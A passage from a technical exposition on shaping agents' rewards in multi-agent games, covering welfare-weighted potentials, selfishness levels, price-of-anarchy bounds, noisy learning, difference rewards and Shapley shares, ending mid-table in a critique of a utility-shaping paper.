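The first inequality also limits how far Φ(a) can fall below its maximum. If $b$ maximizes Φ, the inequality gives Φ(b) − Φ(a) ≤ (P(a) − P(b))/α. The shortfall is therefore at most the range of P divided by α, and in a finite game a large enough α eliminates it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, P counts defectors and W = 4 − P, so the shaped potential is 4α + (1 − α)P. It is highest at mutual defection when α is below 1 and at mutual cooperation when α is above 1. The shaped payoffs are:

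| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 4α, 2 + 4α | 3α, 3 + 3α |
| Defect | 3 + 3α, 3α | 1 + 2α, 1 + 2α |

In the shaped prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields α − 1 more than defecting, whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant once α exceeds 1. If the agents share rewards instead, each can keep at most 2/3 of its own reward without having an incentive to defect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls this maximum the self-interest level and estimates it for more complicated games by training agents.

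The stag hunt turns out less well. Its potential, shifted so that it is 0 when both agents hunt hare, is:

| Outcome | P | W | P + αW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 0 | 6 | 6α |
| One hunts stag | −3 | 3 | 3α − 3 |
| Both hunt stag | −2 | 8 | 8α − 2 |

At α = 1, the maximiser of P + αW changes from the hare outcome to the stag outcome, and W rises from 6 to 8, as the proof requires. But two hare hunters each get 3 + 6α, and one who switches to stag alone gets only 3α, so hunting hare together is an equilibrium for every α. The loss from switching alone, 3 + 3α, even grows with α, because the switch cuts welfare from 6 to 3 and the agent's payoff now includes α times that drop.

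The shaping still helps. A hunter does best to choose stag if it thinks the other will do so with probability above (3 + 3α)/(4 + 8α). That threshold is 3/4 without shaping, 1/2 at α = 1, and close to 3/8 for very large α. The hunters need less confidence in each other, but they still need some. (A designer who can promise payments that depend on both hunters' actions can remove the hare equilibrium.)

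### A bound for games without a potential

A weaker guarantee holds in any game. Suppose that no agent can change its own utility by more than B by switching actions, whatever the others do. Then at every pure equilibrium of the shaped game, no agent can raise Φ by more than B/α by switching actions alone.

To see why, let $a$ be an equilibrium of the shaped game and let agent i consider switching to $b_i$. It doesn't gain by switching, so

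$$\alpha\,[\Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a)] \le u_i(a) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \le B.$$

Dividing by α gives the bound. The same steps work for averages, so at an equilibrium with randomised actions, no single switch raises the expected value of Φ by more than B/α. They also show that if the agents are no-regret learners, then in the long run no agent could have raised the average Φ by more than B/α by playing one fixed action throughout, given the others' actions.

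Published results on nearby games give the same bound as this derivation, which uses only the definition of equilibrium. Dividing the shaped payoffs by α gives $u_i/\alpha + \Phi$, which is close to a team game in which everyone receives Φ. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) defines the distance between two games as the largest difference between an agent's gains from the same switch in each game. Here the distance is at most B/α, so an agent at an equilibrium of the shaped game could gain at most B/α by switching in the team game. The 2ε result that Candogan and colleagues proved earlier also gives B/α, once we subtract a suitable nonstrategic term from each utility.

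In the prisoner's dilemma, B is 1, and each switch from defection to cooperation raises welfare by 1. When α is above 1, B/α is below 1, so no pure equilibrium can include a defector. The bound therefore gives the exact threshold, α = 1. In the stag hunt, B is 3, but the bound does not exclude the hare equilibrium at any α, because welfare falls when any one player switches away from it.

In the service example, a game with no potential, two agents choose quality levels from 0 to 7 and the lower one earns a bonus. Let Φ be the service's quality q. When both agents choose quality k, each gets (1 + α)k + 2. If one agent alone lowers its quality to k − 1, it gets (1 + α)(k − 1) + 4, which is better when α is below 1 and worse when α is above 1. If one agent alone raises its quality, q stays the same and that agent loses its bonus of 2.

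Below α = 1 the only pure equilibrium is 0 and 0. Above α = 1 all eight ties are equilibria, so the bonus makes the best outcome stable but leaves the worst one stable too. The bad ties are also more stable than in the version without any bonus, where an agent could raise its quality alone without lowering its payoff. At 0 and 0 neither agent can raise q alone, so the bound holds even though q is 7 below its maximum. The guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time, not improvements that need two agents to move together.

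### How large the weight must be

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some pure equilibrium of the game with payoffs $u_i + \alpha W$ has the highest possible welfare. The α needed for a particular outcome with the highest welfare is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the welfare lost, among all switches that would benefit the switching agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and welfare falls by 1, so the level is 1. In the stag hunt it is 0, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium.

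They also prove that if the property holds at one α, it holds at every larger one. This is the closest published result to the monotonicity result above. It applies to any game and concerns whether some best outcome is stable, whereas the result above needs a potential, allows any Φ, and tracks the outcome that maximises the shaped potential, even at weights too low to make a best outcome stable.

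The weight needed can fall or rise with the number of agents. Suppose each of n agents can give up 1 unit of payoff to give every other agent 2. The selfishness level is then 1/(2(n − 1) − 1), which is 1 for two agents and 1/17 for ten. Defection does more total harm in a larger group, so a smaller weight on welfare is enough to deter it. In a public goods game, by contrast, agents contribute money to a pot, and a manager doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. The selfishness level is then 1 − 2/n, which is 0 for two agents and 0.8 for ten. A contributed dollar produces the same total benefit in a larger group, but the contributor receives a smaller share of it.

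No α works for matching pennies, because its welfare is always zero and the shaping term adds nothing. Apt and Schäfer show that a finite game has a finite selfishness level exactly when it has a welfare optimum from which no agent would gain by switching alone to another welfare optimum. In every finite game with an ordinal potential, the welfare optimum with the highest potential meets this condition. Adding a constant to everyone's payoffs leaves the selfishness level unchanged but can change the price of anarchy.

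A low selfishness level doesn't rule out bad equilibria, because the level depends only on the best equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer considered defining it by the worst equilibrium instead, but found that it would often be infinite. In their example, two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for every α, since neither agent can raise either payoff by switching alone.

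### When more weight creates a worse equilibrium

Raising α can create a bad equilibrium that the original game lacked. Suppose two agents each need one of two facilities, which cost 3 and 1, and agents who use the same facility split its cost. Without shaping, it is not an equilibrium for both to use the expensive facility, because each pays 1.5 and could pay 1 by switching to the cheap one. The only equilibrium is for both to use the cheap facility, at a total cost of 1.

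Each agent now also bears α times the total cost. If one agent leaves the expensive facility alone, the other still pays for it, so the total cost rises from 3 to 4. The leaver's own cost falls by 0.5, but it bears an extra α from the rise in the total. Once α reaches 1/2, staying at the expensive facility is therefore an equilibrium, with three times the necessary cost. The game has an exact potential P, and the maximiser of P + αW is always the cheap facility, so the monotonicity result still holds, but it doesn't apply to the equilibrium at the expensive facility.

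Chen and colleagues find the same pattern across whole classes of games. For games with costs, they divide the total cost at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total, so a larger ratio is worse. For games with payoffs, they divide the highest possible welfare by welfare at the worst equilibrium. Converted to the weight α used here, the limits they derive or cite are:

| Type of game | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
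|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with linear costs | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing among n agents | n | 2n | no limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion games where everyone picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In utility games, agents choose resources and welfare depends on which resources they cover, with diminishing returns. The last row includes only equilibria in which no agent randomises. Each figure is the worst case over a class of games, and the worst game can differ from one weight to another, so a rising row doesn't mean that every game in the class gets worse.

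Chen and colleagues' explanation, which fits the facilities example, is that altruistic agents also care about the harm a change would do to others, so more outcomes are stable, including good ones. They show that in linear congestion games, total cost at the best equilibrium is at most 2 times the minimum at α = 0 and at most 4/3 times the minimum at α = 1, and that this bound approaches 1 as α grows.

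A designer who uses a large α therefore also needs to rule out bad equilibria or steer the agents away from them, for example with a suitably shaped shared objective or a suitable learning rule. Neither reduces the cost of giving every agent the whole of αΦ, although terms based on each agent's own effect on the others can be cheaper.

### Concave objectives

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, as with a dome. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members, as an interval does. Suppose each agent chooses from a convex set of actions that doesn't depend on the others' choices, and P + αΦ is smooth and concave in all their actions together. Then every pure equilibrium maximises P + αΦ. If the function is strictly concave, meaning its graph has no straight segments, there is at most one equilibrium.

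At an equilibrium, no agent can raise P + αΦ by making a small change to its own action. If P + αΦ is smooth, its slope in any joint direction is the sum of its slopes in each agent's direction, so no small joint change can raise it either. If it is also concave, it has no higher value elsewhere, so the equilibrium is a global maximum.

Two firms that sell the same product illustrate this. Each chooses an output $s_i$ and earns $s_i(1 - s_1 - s_2)$, because more output lowers the price. The game has the potential $s_1 + s_2 - s_1^2 - s_2^2 - s_1s_2$, which is strictly concave, and welfare here means joint profit, which is also concave. The single equilibrium for each α is:

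| α | Each firm's output | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.2222 |
| 1 | 2/7 | 0.2449 |
| 10 | 11/43 | 0.2499 |
| Joint optimum | 1/4 | 0.2500 |

Apt and Schäfer show that games of this kind have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that no finite α makes the joint optimum an exact equilibrium. This is because, at the optimum, a tiny increase in one firm's output raises its own profit at a steady rate but has almost no effect on joint profit. The table shows that the equilibrium still gets very close to the optimum. The choice of Φ also matters, because the firms' joint optimum is what a cartel would choose, which means a higher price for their customers.

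All the conditions matter. The lower of two quality levels is a concave function of those levels, but it is not differentiable where they are equal, so two agents who care only about q can get stuck at any tie, even if they can choose any level between 0 and 7. In the stag hunt, letting the hunters randomise makes their action sets convex, but the shaped potential is not concave. If the hunters choose stag with probabilities x and y, the potential contains the term (4 + 8α)xy, which makes it curve upwards as x and y rise together, and it still has two peaks.

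Concavity also helps in games without a potential. Suppose each agent chooses a number from an interval of length D, and its utility never changes by more than G per unit of its own action. If Φ is smooth and concave, then at every pure equilibrium of the shaped game, Φ is within nGD/α of its highest value, where n is the number of agents. At an equilibrium, the rate at which Φ rises as one agent moves towards its action in the outcome that maximises Φ, multiplied by the distance to that action, is at most GD/α. Otherwise the agent would gain by moving. Summing over the agents, the initial slope of Φ along the straight line to the maximising outcome predicts a total rise of at most nGD/α, and a concave function can't rise faster than its initial slope. This bounds the gap to the global optimum, which B/α alone does not.

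### Noisy learning

When the objective isn't concave, occasional mistakes can get agents out of a bad equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent updates at a time. It works out the payoff each of its actions would give if the other agents repeated their latest actions, then picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{payoff}}$. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and when β is large it almost always picks a best response.

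In an exact potential game, these updates lead to a simple long-run pattern. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the standard result, which for the shaped game says that the long-run probability of outcome $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta\,(P(a) + \alpha\Phi(a))}.$$

We can check this by comparing two outcomes that differ only in agent i's action. The agent is $e^{\beta \times \text{gain}}$ times as likely to choose one action as the other, and its gain equals the difference in the potential. With the probabilities above, the agents therefore move between the two outcomes equally often in each direction, so those probabilities stay the same over time. For large β, nearly all the probability is on the outcome that maximises the potential. Maddux and colleagues call this outcome efficient, but it is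 efficient in the ordinary sense only if it also maximises the shared objective.

Log-linear learning makes the monotonicity result useful by bringing the agents to the outcome that the result describes. In the stag hunt with β = 1 and no shaping, the agents hunt hare together about 81% of the time in the long run. With α = 2, they hunt stag together about 88% of the time. Raising β to 2 while keeping α = 2 increases this to about 98%.

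Agents may take a very long time to reach the stag outcome, though. At α = 2, a hare hunter loses 9 by switching to stag alone. With β = 1, it makes this mistake about once in 8,100 updates, and half the time it switches back before the other hunter can join it. Two agents that start with hare therefore need about 16,000 updates on average to reach the stag outcome. With β = 2, they need about 130 million.

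A larger α eases this trade-off if the designer also controls β. Suppose the designer wants the stag outcome to be 99 times as likely as the hare outcome in the long run. Direct calculation for two agents that start with hare gives:

| α | β required | Average updates to reach the stag outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.30 | about 1.9 billion |
| 5 | 0.57 | about 62,000 |
| 10 | 0.26 | about 9,100 |

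Raising α widens the gap between the two peaks faster than it deepens the valley between them, so the designer can let the agents make more mistakes and still get a reliable result. If the designer raises α but keeps β fixed, the agents stay stuck for longer.

Reaching the best outcome is harder in large groups. Maddux and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds needed in any exact potential game where each agent has at least four actions, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of agents. For five agents with four actions each, a potential between 0 and 1, a single best outcome whose potential is 0.1 above the next best, and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, their formula gives more than $10^{180}$ rounds. Actual learning may be far quicker, but finding the maximiser is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every potential game unless a widely held conjecture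 in computer science is false.

Convergence can be much faster when agents belong to a few populations and care only about how many members of each population choose each action. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies log-linear learning for these games so that the worst-case convergence time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, even if agents come and go. A fleet of identical delivery robots might fit these assumptions, but a market of differently built agents probably wouldn't.

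The rule also requires a lot of information, since each agent has to know what every one of its actions would have earned. Maddux and colleagues show that a variant in which an agent compares only two actions per round has a similar time limit, and that small errors in the observed utilities do little harm. In a network where payoffs depend only on neighbours, as in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026), an agent needs to observe only its neighbours' actions.

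Agents' attitudes to risk can also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that noisy learners in games with two actions settle on the same equilibrium whatever their attitude to risk, provided that one equilibrium is both the most rewarding and the safest. Adding αW never makes the stag hunt meet this condition. A hare hunter's lowest possible payoff is 3 + 3α and a stag hunter's is 3α, so hare remains the safer choice by 3 at every α.

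If the original game has no potential, log-linear learning has only a weak guarantee. Candogan and colleagues (2011) show that in a game at distance δ from a potential game, the outcomes that remain likely as the noise vanishes have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum, where h is the number of possible outcomes. With Φ as the potential and B/α as the distance, Φ at those outcomes is within 4B(h − 1)/α of its maximum. In the stag hunt, this bound guarantees the stag outcome only when α exceeds 18, although any α above 1 is enough. With ten agents and ten actions each, h is ten billion, so the bound is useless for any practical α.

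## Building the added term from each agent's effect on the others

A designer who adds αΦ to every agent's payoff pays each agent for the whole objective. Much of that money can be wasted, because an agent responds only to the part of its payment that depends on its own action.

Write $t_i(a)$ for the shaping term that the designer adds to agent i's utility. A game has an exact potential if each agent's payoff equals that potential plus a nonstrategic term, so Φ is an exact potential of the shaped game if and only if

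$$u_i(a) + t_i(a) - \Phi(a) = h_i(a_{-i})$$

for every agent i. In other words, the left side must not change when agent i changes its own action. Rearranging gives $t_i(a) = \Phi(a) - u_i(a) + h_i(a_{-i})$. The designer makes up the difference between the agent's aim and the shared objective, and can then add or subtract any amount that depends only on what the others do.

If Φ is welfare, agent i's own utility cancels and leaves the sum of the others' utilities, plus $h_i$. A convenient choice of $h_i$ compares the others' situation with what it would have been under some default action $d_i$:

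$$t_i(a) = \sum_{j \ne i} \left[\, u_j(a) - u_j(d_i, a_{-i}) \,\right].$$

This is an externality payment. An externality is an effect on others that an agent's own payoff leaves out, and the payment adds that effect to the payoff. The agent receives money if its action leaves the others better off than the default would, and pays if it leaves them worse off.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects always costs the other agent 2, since the other's payoff falls from 2 to 0 or from 3 to 1. If the default is to defect, the externality payment is a bonus of 2 for cooperating. If the default is to cooperate, it is a fine of 2 for defecting. An agent's payoffs are then:

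| | Bonus of 2 for cooperating | Fine of 2 for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 4 | 2 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 2 | 0 |
| Defect against a defector | 1 | −1 |
| Designer's total payment when both cooperate | 4 | 0 |

Under either scheme, cooperating earns an agent 1 more than defecting, which is exactly what it adds to welfare. Both agents therefore cooperate. The designer pays 4 with the bonus and nothing with the fine, though the fine works only if the designer could collect it. (Agents can also pay each other, so that the money doesn't have to come from the designer.)

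A smaller bonus or fine could also work, but the designer can calculate the amount of 2 from the harm to the other agent, without knowing how much the defector gains. Suppose one agent gains 2.5 by defecting while the harm is still 2. Its defection raises welfare by 0.5, and the agent will still defect if the fine is 2. A fine large enough to stop every defection would reduce welfare.

The designer still has to know the other agents' utilities, and if it has to ask, the agents may have reasons to lie. When Φ is something other than welfare, $u_i$ doesn't cancel, so the designer needs to know $u_i$ too. In the service example, where Φ is the quality q, the shaping term would have to subtract exactly the bonus an agent gets for choosing the lower number.

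The designer can also keep the agents' original payoffs and add to them. If the original game has the exact potential P, adding $\alpha[\Phi(a) - \Phi(d_i, a_{-i})]$ to each agent i's payoff gives the shaped game the potential P + αΦ, just as adding αΦ does. In the stag hunt with α = 1, adding W costs the designer 16 when both agents hunt stag. With hare as the default, the cost is 10, and with stag as the default it is zero. The equilibria are the same in all three cases, and both agents hunting hare is still one of them. With stag as the default, the designer pays each agent 3 when both hunt hare, because either one would lower welfare from 6 to 3 by switching to stag alone.

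### Difference rewards

An engineer who writes the agents' rewards from scratch has no $u_i$ to cancel. The whole reward can then be the objective with the agent's action minus the objective with a default in its place:

$$D_i(a) = \Phi(a) - \Phi(d_i, a_{-i}).$$

This is a difference reward. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which the subtracted term can be any function of the other agents' moves. One version measures how the total would have changed if the agent had never existed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him. Economists usually call the same quantity a marginal contribution, and Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) point out the equivalence in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria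 and Price of Anarchy*.

In the example of two robots that watch sites worth 10 and 6, suppose the default is for a robot to be absent. A robot alone at a site then earns the site's full value. If both robots watch the same site, each earns nothing, because the site would still be watched if either one left.

Difference rewards produce the same equilibria as giving every agent Φ. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) therefore calculates the price of anarchy for one scheme and applies it to the other. The practical advantages of difference rewards over giving every agent Φ are in what an agent needs to know and how easily it can learn.

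Any part of Φ that an agent can't affect cancels out of its difference reward. If Φ is a sum over sites, a robot needs to know only about the sites it might use. Rewarding each router in a computer network with the total throughput, however, means sending it that total at every time step, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes. If Φ doesn't split into local parts, local information is no longer enough. Calculating the difference rewards then requires working out what Φ would have been with each agent's default in place, which takes a model of the system or an extra run for every agent.

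The cancellation also removes noise. Suppose Φ is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, which vary independently and by similar amounts. Each agent's contribution then accounts for only about 1% of the variation in Φ, so Φ gives an agent little information about whether its last action helped. A difference reward removes the variation that comes from the other 99 agents.

Changing the default changes how large and noisy the rewards are, but not the incentives. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the "aristocrat utility", which avoids picking a default by subtracting the average of Φ over the agent's own current mix of actions. Suppose the other robot is at the better site and this one chooses between the sites with equal probability. Φ is 10 if it joins the other robot and 16 if it goes to the empty site, so the average is 13 and the rewards are −3 and +3. The learning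 algorithm has to hold that average fixed while it adjusts the robot's probabilities. Otherwise the expected reward is zero for every mix, and the robot has nothing to learn from.

Often nobody can calculate Φ for an action the agent did not take. Multi-agent learning systems then train a critic, a neural network that estimates the value of a joint action, and replace the agent's action with the default in the critic's input. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, so the method works even when actions are continuous and there is no obvious "do nothing" action. Drawing from past actions should also keep the critic's estimates more accurate, since the critic was trained on similar actions.

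*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests difference rewards on agents built from language models. Several regional agents each write an intermediate text, and a global agent combines the texts into a report. A regional agent's reward is the score of the full report minus the score of a report that the global agent writes without that agent's text. In normal use the global agent receives every text, so the difference partly measures how well the global agent handles an unfamiliar input.

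In theory, this distortion doesn't change which text is best for the regional agent to write, because the score without its text can't depend on what it wrote. But the distortion matters if someone uses the rewards to compare the agents' contributions, for example to decide which agent to remove.

### Shapley shares

Difference rewards rarely add up to the total. When both robots watch the better site, they earn 0 between them although the site is worth 10. Shapley shares do add up. To calculate them, suppose that the agents in a group S arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with what it adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

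$$\phi_i(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|S|-|T|-1)!}{|S|!}\,\left[\,v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\,\right],$$

where $v(T)$ is the value that the members of T would produce without the rest, and |T| is the number of agents in T. In any order, the credits add up to $v(S)$, so the averages do too. At a site worth 10, the first robot to arrive adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. The rule that splits a site's value among the robots there, which appeared earlier as one of the engineer's options, is therefore a Shapley rule.

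Calculating these shares generally requires the value of every subgroup of agents, and a group of 20 contains more than a million subgroups. The calculation is easy when a resource's value depends only on how many agents use it, because each user then gets an equal share. *Distributed control and game design* notes that, of the payment rules it studies for such resources, only equal sharing produces payments that always add up to the total.

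Shapley shares also give the game an exact potential, but it is the one found earlier for robots that split a site's value, not Φ:

| | Both at the site worth 10 | One at each site | Both at the site worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value Φ | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Sum of difference rewards | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Potential under difference rewards | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Sum of Shapley shares | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Potential under Shapley shares | 15 | 16 | 9 |

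The two robots' rewards cannot add up to Φ and also have Φ as an exact potential. If Φ is a potential, each robot's reward is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other robot's position. If the rewards also add up to Φ, then Φ must be a function of the first robot's position plus a function of the second's. Φ would then have the same total over the two outcomes where the robots share a site as over the two where they separate. But the total is 10 + 6 = 16 when they share a site and 16 + 16 = 32 when they separate.

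Shapley shares are difference rewards for a different objective, the potential. Each robot at the shared site gets 5, which is how much the potential would fall if that robot left, since the potential at that site is 15 with two robots and 10 with one. The robots therefore act as if they were trying to increase the potential rather than the total value.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that if a rule's shares always add up to the total welfare, and the rule guarantees a pure equilibrium whatever the welfare function and the available actions, then it must be a generalised weighted Shapley value. Rules of this kind can give some agents more weight than others or priority over them.

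Under Shapley shares, the robots follow a different potential, so the best outcome may not be an equilibrium. Suppose one robot can watch only a site worth 10, and a second can either join it or watch a site worth 4 alone. The best total is 14, but the second robot earns 5 by joining and 4 at the other site, so it joins and the total is 10. Under difference rewards, it would earn nothing by joining, so it would go to the other site.

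### The one-half limit

Many objectives have diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds less the more others already contribute. For example, a second camera on the same site is worth less than the first. Suppose that Φ has diminishing returns and never falls when an agent contributes something extra. Suppose also that each agent earns at least its marginal contribution and that the rewards add up to at most Φ, as in Piliouras and colleagues' definition of a valid utility game. Then every pure equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value of Φ.

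To prove it, let $a$ be an equilibrium and $o$ the best outcome. Imagine that every agent could take its action in $o$ in addition to its action in $a$. The total would be at least Φ(o), since extra contributions never lower it. Diminishing returns imply that agent i's extra action adds no more in this crowded situation than it would if agent i switched to it and the others stayed where they were. By the first condition, what it would add in that case is at most agent i's reward for switching. Hence

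$$\Phi(o) \;\le\; \Phi(a) + \sum_i u_i(o_i, a_{-i}) \;\le\; \Phi(a) + \sum_i u_i(a) \;\le\; 2\,\Phi(a).$$

The second step holds because no agent gains by switching away from an equilibrium, and the third holds because the rewards add up to at most Φ. Difference rewards (with absence as the default) and Shapley shares both meet the two conditions.

For difference rewards, one half is the best possible guarantee, even with two agents. In one example, agent 1 chooses between site A, worth 1, and site B, worth 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Agent 2 chooses between site A and site C, worth ε. Each site's value counts once, even if both agents watch it.

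| | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 1 | 1 + ε |
| Agent 1 at B | 2 − ε | 1 |

The entries are the total values. If agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at C, agent 1 would lose ε by moving to B. Agent 2 would also lose ε by moving to A, where it would add nothing. This is therefore a strict equilibrium, with a total of 1 + ε. The best outcome has agent 1 at B and agent 2 at A, for a total of 2 − ε. As ε approaches zero, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the best total approaches one half.

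Shapley shares would avoid the problem here. Agent 2 would earn 1/2 by joining agent 1 at A. Agent 1 would then earn more by moving to B, and the best outcome would be the only equilibrium. But Shapley shares can also lead to a poor equilibrium. Suppose n agents can all watch a site worth 1, and each also has a private site worth slightly less than 1/n. If they all share the main site, each gets 1/n and none gains by leaving. Their total is 1, but the best possible total is close to 2 − 1/n. The equilibrium total is therefore about two-thirds of the best total with two agents and about 53% with ten.

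The guarantee improves when returns diminish more slowly. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that all have the same options, pick one resource each and receive Shapley shares. If $W_r(k)$ is the value of resource r with k users, the best total is at most

$$1 + \max_{r,\; k \le m \le n}\left\{ \frac{W_r(k)}{W_r(m)} - \frac{k}{m} \right\}$$

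times the total at any pure equilibrium. When every site's value stays the same however many agents use it, this is 2 − 1/n, as in the example above. When value grows with the square root of the number of users, the formula gives at most 1.25, so every equilibrium achieves at least 80% of the best total. Marden and Roughgarden also give a two-agent example with square-root values, in which agents that receive difference rewards can get stuck at about 71% of the best total. Shapley shares guarantee roughly 77% in games of that kind, even when the agents' options differ.

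Better rules than these two exist. *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) shows how to design utilities that guarantee a fraction 1 − c/e of the best total, where e is about 2.718 and the curvature c measures how strongly returns diminish. The guarantee is 100% at c = 0, where the agents' contributions add up, and about 63% at c = 1, where an agent may add nothing once others are present. The 63% is the figure given earlier for covering problems.

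If Φ lacks diminishing returns, the guarantee can disappear entirely. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) shows this for projects that need several skills. Suppose a project worth 100 needs two agents, each of whom could do a private job worth 1 instead. If both do their private jobs, neither gains by moving to the project alone, so this is an equilibrium with a total value of 2. Difference rewards also break the second condition, because each agent on the project would earn 100, or 200 in all. The paper also finds much better guarantees if agents can switch in groups.

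Piliouras and colleagues doubt that worst cases like these are much use to a designer. They find that the bad equilibria are unstable in the standard congestion games used to show that price-of-anarchy bounds are tight. At these equilibria, agents are exactly indifferent between good and bad actions, and common learning methods move away from them. Small changes to the payoffs can make the bad equilibria stable, but then almost no starting point leads to them.

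In the two-agent example, this holds for one type of learning but not for another. Suppose ε is 0.01 and both agents shift probability in very small steps towards actions with higher payoffs, which is the limiting form of the learning method that Bichler and colleagues tested. A direct calculation shows that only about one in 3,000 starting points leads to the bad equilibrium. If the agents instead start at a random outcome and take turns switching to their best responses, with either equally likely to go first, they end up at the bad equilibrium half the time. Whether the one-half limit matters in practice therefore depends on how the agents learn. Occasional mistakes would also help agents escape the bad equilibrium, since an agent loses only 0.01 by leaving it.

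A similar limit applies when a designer has a fixed budget B and doesn't know what it costs each agent to take part. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform of this kind, where contributors decide whether to join. If S is the set of contributors who join and v(S) its value to the platform, contributor i receives

$$B \times \frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)},$$

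so its marginal contribution determines its share of the budget. With diminishing returns, the payments never exceed B. Contributor i, with cost $c_i$, gains by joining exactly when $v(S)(1 - c_i/B)$, with i included in S, is larger than the value without i. The function $v(S)\prod_{i \in S}(1 - c_i/B)$ is therefore an ordinal potential, and a pure equilibrium always exists, although the contributors may need a very long time to reach it.

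If no contributor's cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, every pure equilibrium achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value that the platform could buy if it knew all the costs. This bound is 47% for λ = 0.1 and approaches one half as λ shrinks. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. They also found a case in which dividing the budget in proportion to Shapley values leaves the game with no pure equilibrium. Shapley shares lose their usual guarantee because the designer divides a fixed budget instead of the value itself. No-regret learners still achieve about half the best value on average under either rule.

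### Prices instead of individual payments

Calculating every agent's effect on every other agent is a lot of work in a large system. It takes less work to publish one number, such as a price that rises when a resource is scarce, and let each agent respond to it. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games* (Smith, Dong and Yang, 2025) proposes a method of this kind. The designer adds prices or penalties to each agent's payoff so that the agent gains from a small change in its action exactly when that change increases welfare. The agents never exchange messages.

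Their method grew out of work on wireless devices, each of which picks its transmission power $p_i$. Device i's utility is

$$u_i(p) = v_i(R_i(p)) - \lambda\, c_i(p_i), \qquad R_i(p) = e^{-(\kappa/\gamma_i(p))^{\beta}},$$

where $R_i$ is the share of its messages that get through, $v_i$ is the value of that reliability, $c_i$ is the cost of power, and λ is a price. The ratio $\gamma_i$ compares the device's signal with noise and interference from other devices, and κ and β set the shape of the reliability curve. Welfare is the sum of these utilities.

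In Theorem 1, they claim that welfare is an exact potential of this game, and that if welfare is also strictly concave, the only equilibrium is therefore the best outcome. Their proof compares welfare before and after device i changes its power, and keeps only device i's own terms. But a device that raises its power also interferes with the others and lowers their reliability, so their terms change too. They repeat this omission in two later propositions.

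A small example shows the gap. Let two devices choose powers between 1 and 2, with $\gamma_1 = p_1/(1 + p_2)$ and $\gamma_2 = p_2/(1 + p_1)$. Set κ and β to 1, let each device's value equal its reliability, and let power cost 0.2 per unit. If both start at power 1 and device 1 moves to 2, its reliability rises from 0.135 to 0.368, and its utility rises by 0.033 after the extra cost. Device 2's reliability falls from 0.135 to 0.050, so welfare falls by 0.053. Under Theorem 1, device 1's utility and welfare should change by the same amount. The game also fails the derivative test, so it has no exact potential.

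The condition at the start of this section implies that, without a shaping term, welfare is an exact potential only if no agent's action affects the sum of the other agents' utilities. Theorem 1 is therefore correct if each agent's reliability depends only on its own action. Otherwise the designer has to charge agents for the interference they cause, which an externality payment does. With power 1 as the default, device 1 would pay 0.086 for moving to power 2, and its payoff would then fall by 0.053, the same amount as welfare. The price λ doesn't charge for interference, because it multiplies a cost that already counts in welfare.

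A single price can work when agents affect each other only through a shared capacity. A unit of computing time that one agent takes is a unit that the others can't have, whoever takes it, so everyone should pay the same amount per unit. The paper's second experiment has this form. In it, 60 bidding bots compete for computing capacity of 20 units, and each requests between 0 and 1. The price rises when total requests exceed capacity and falls when they are below it. Smith and colleagues compare bots with shaped utilities to bots that respond only to the price, over 500 rounds, and report medians from 100 runs:

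| | Shaped utilities | Price only |
|---|---|---|
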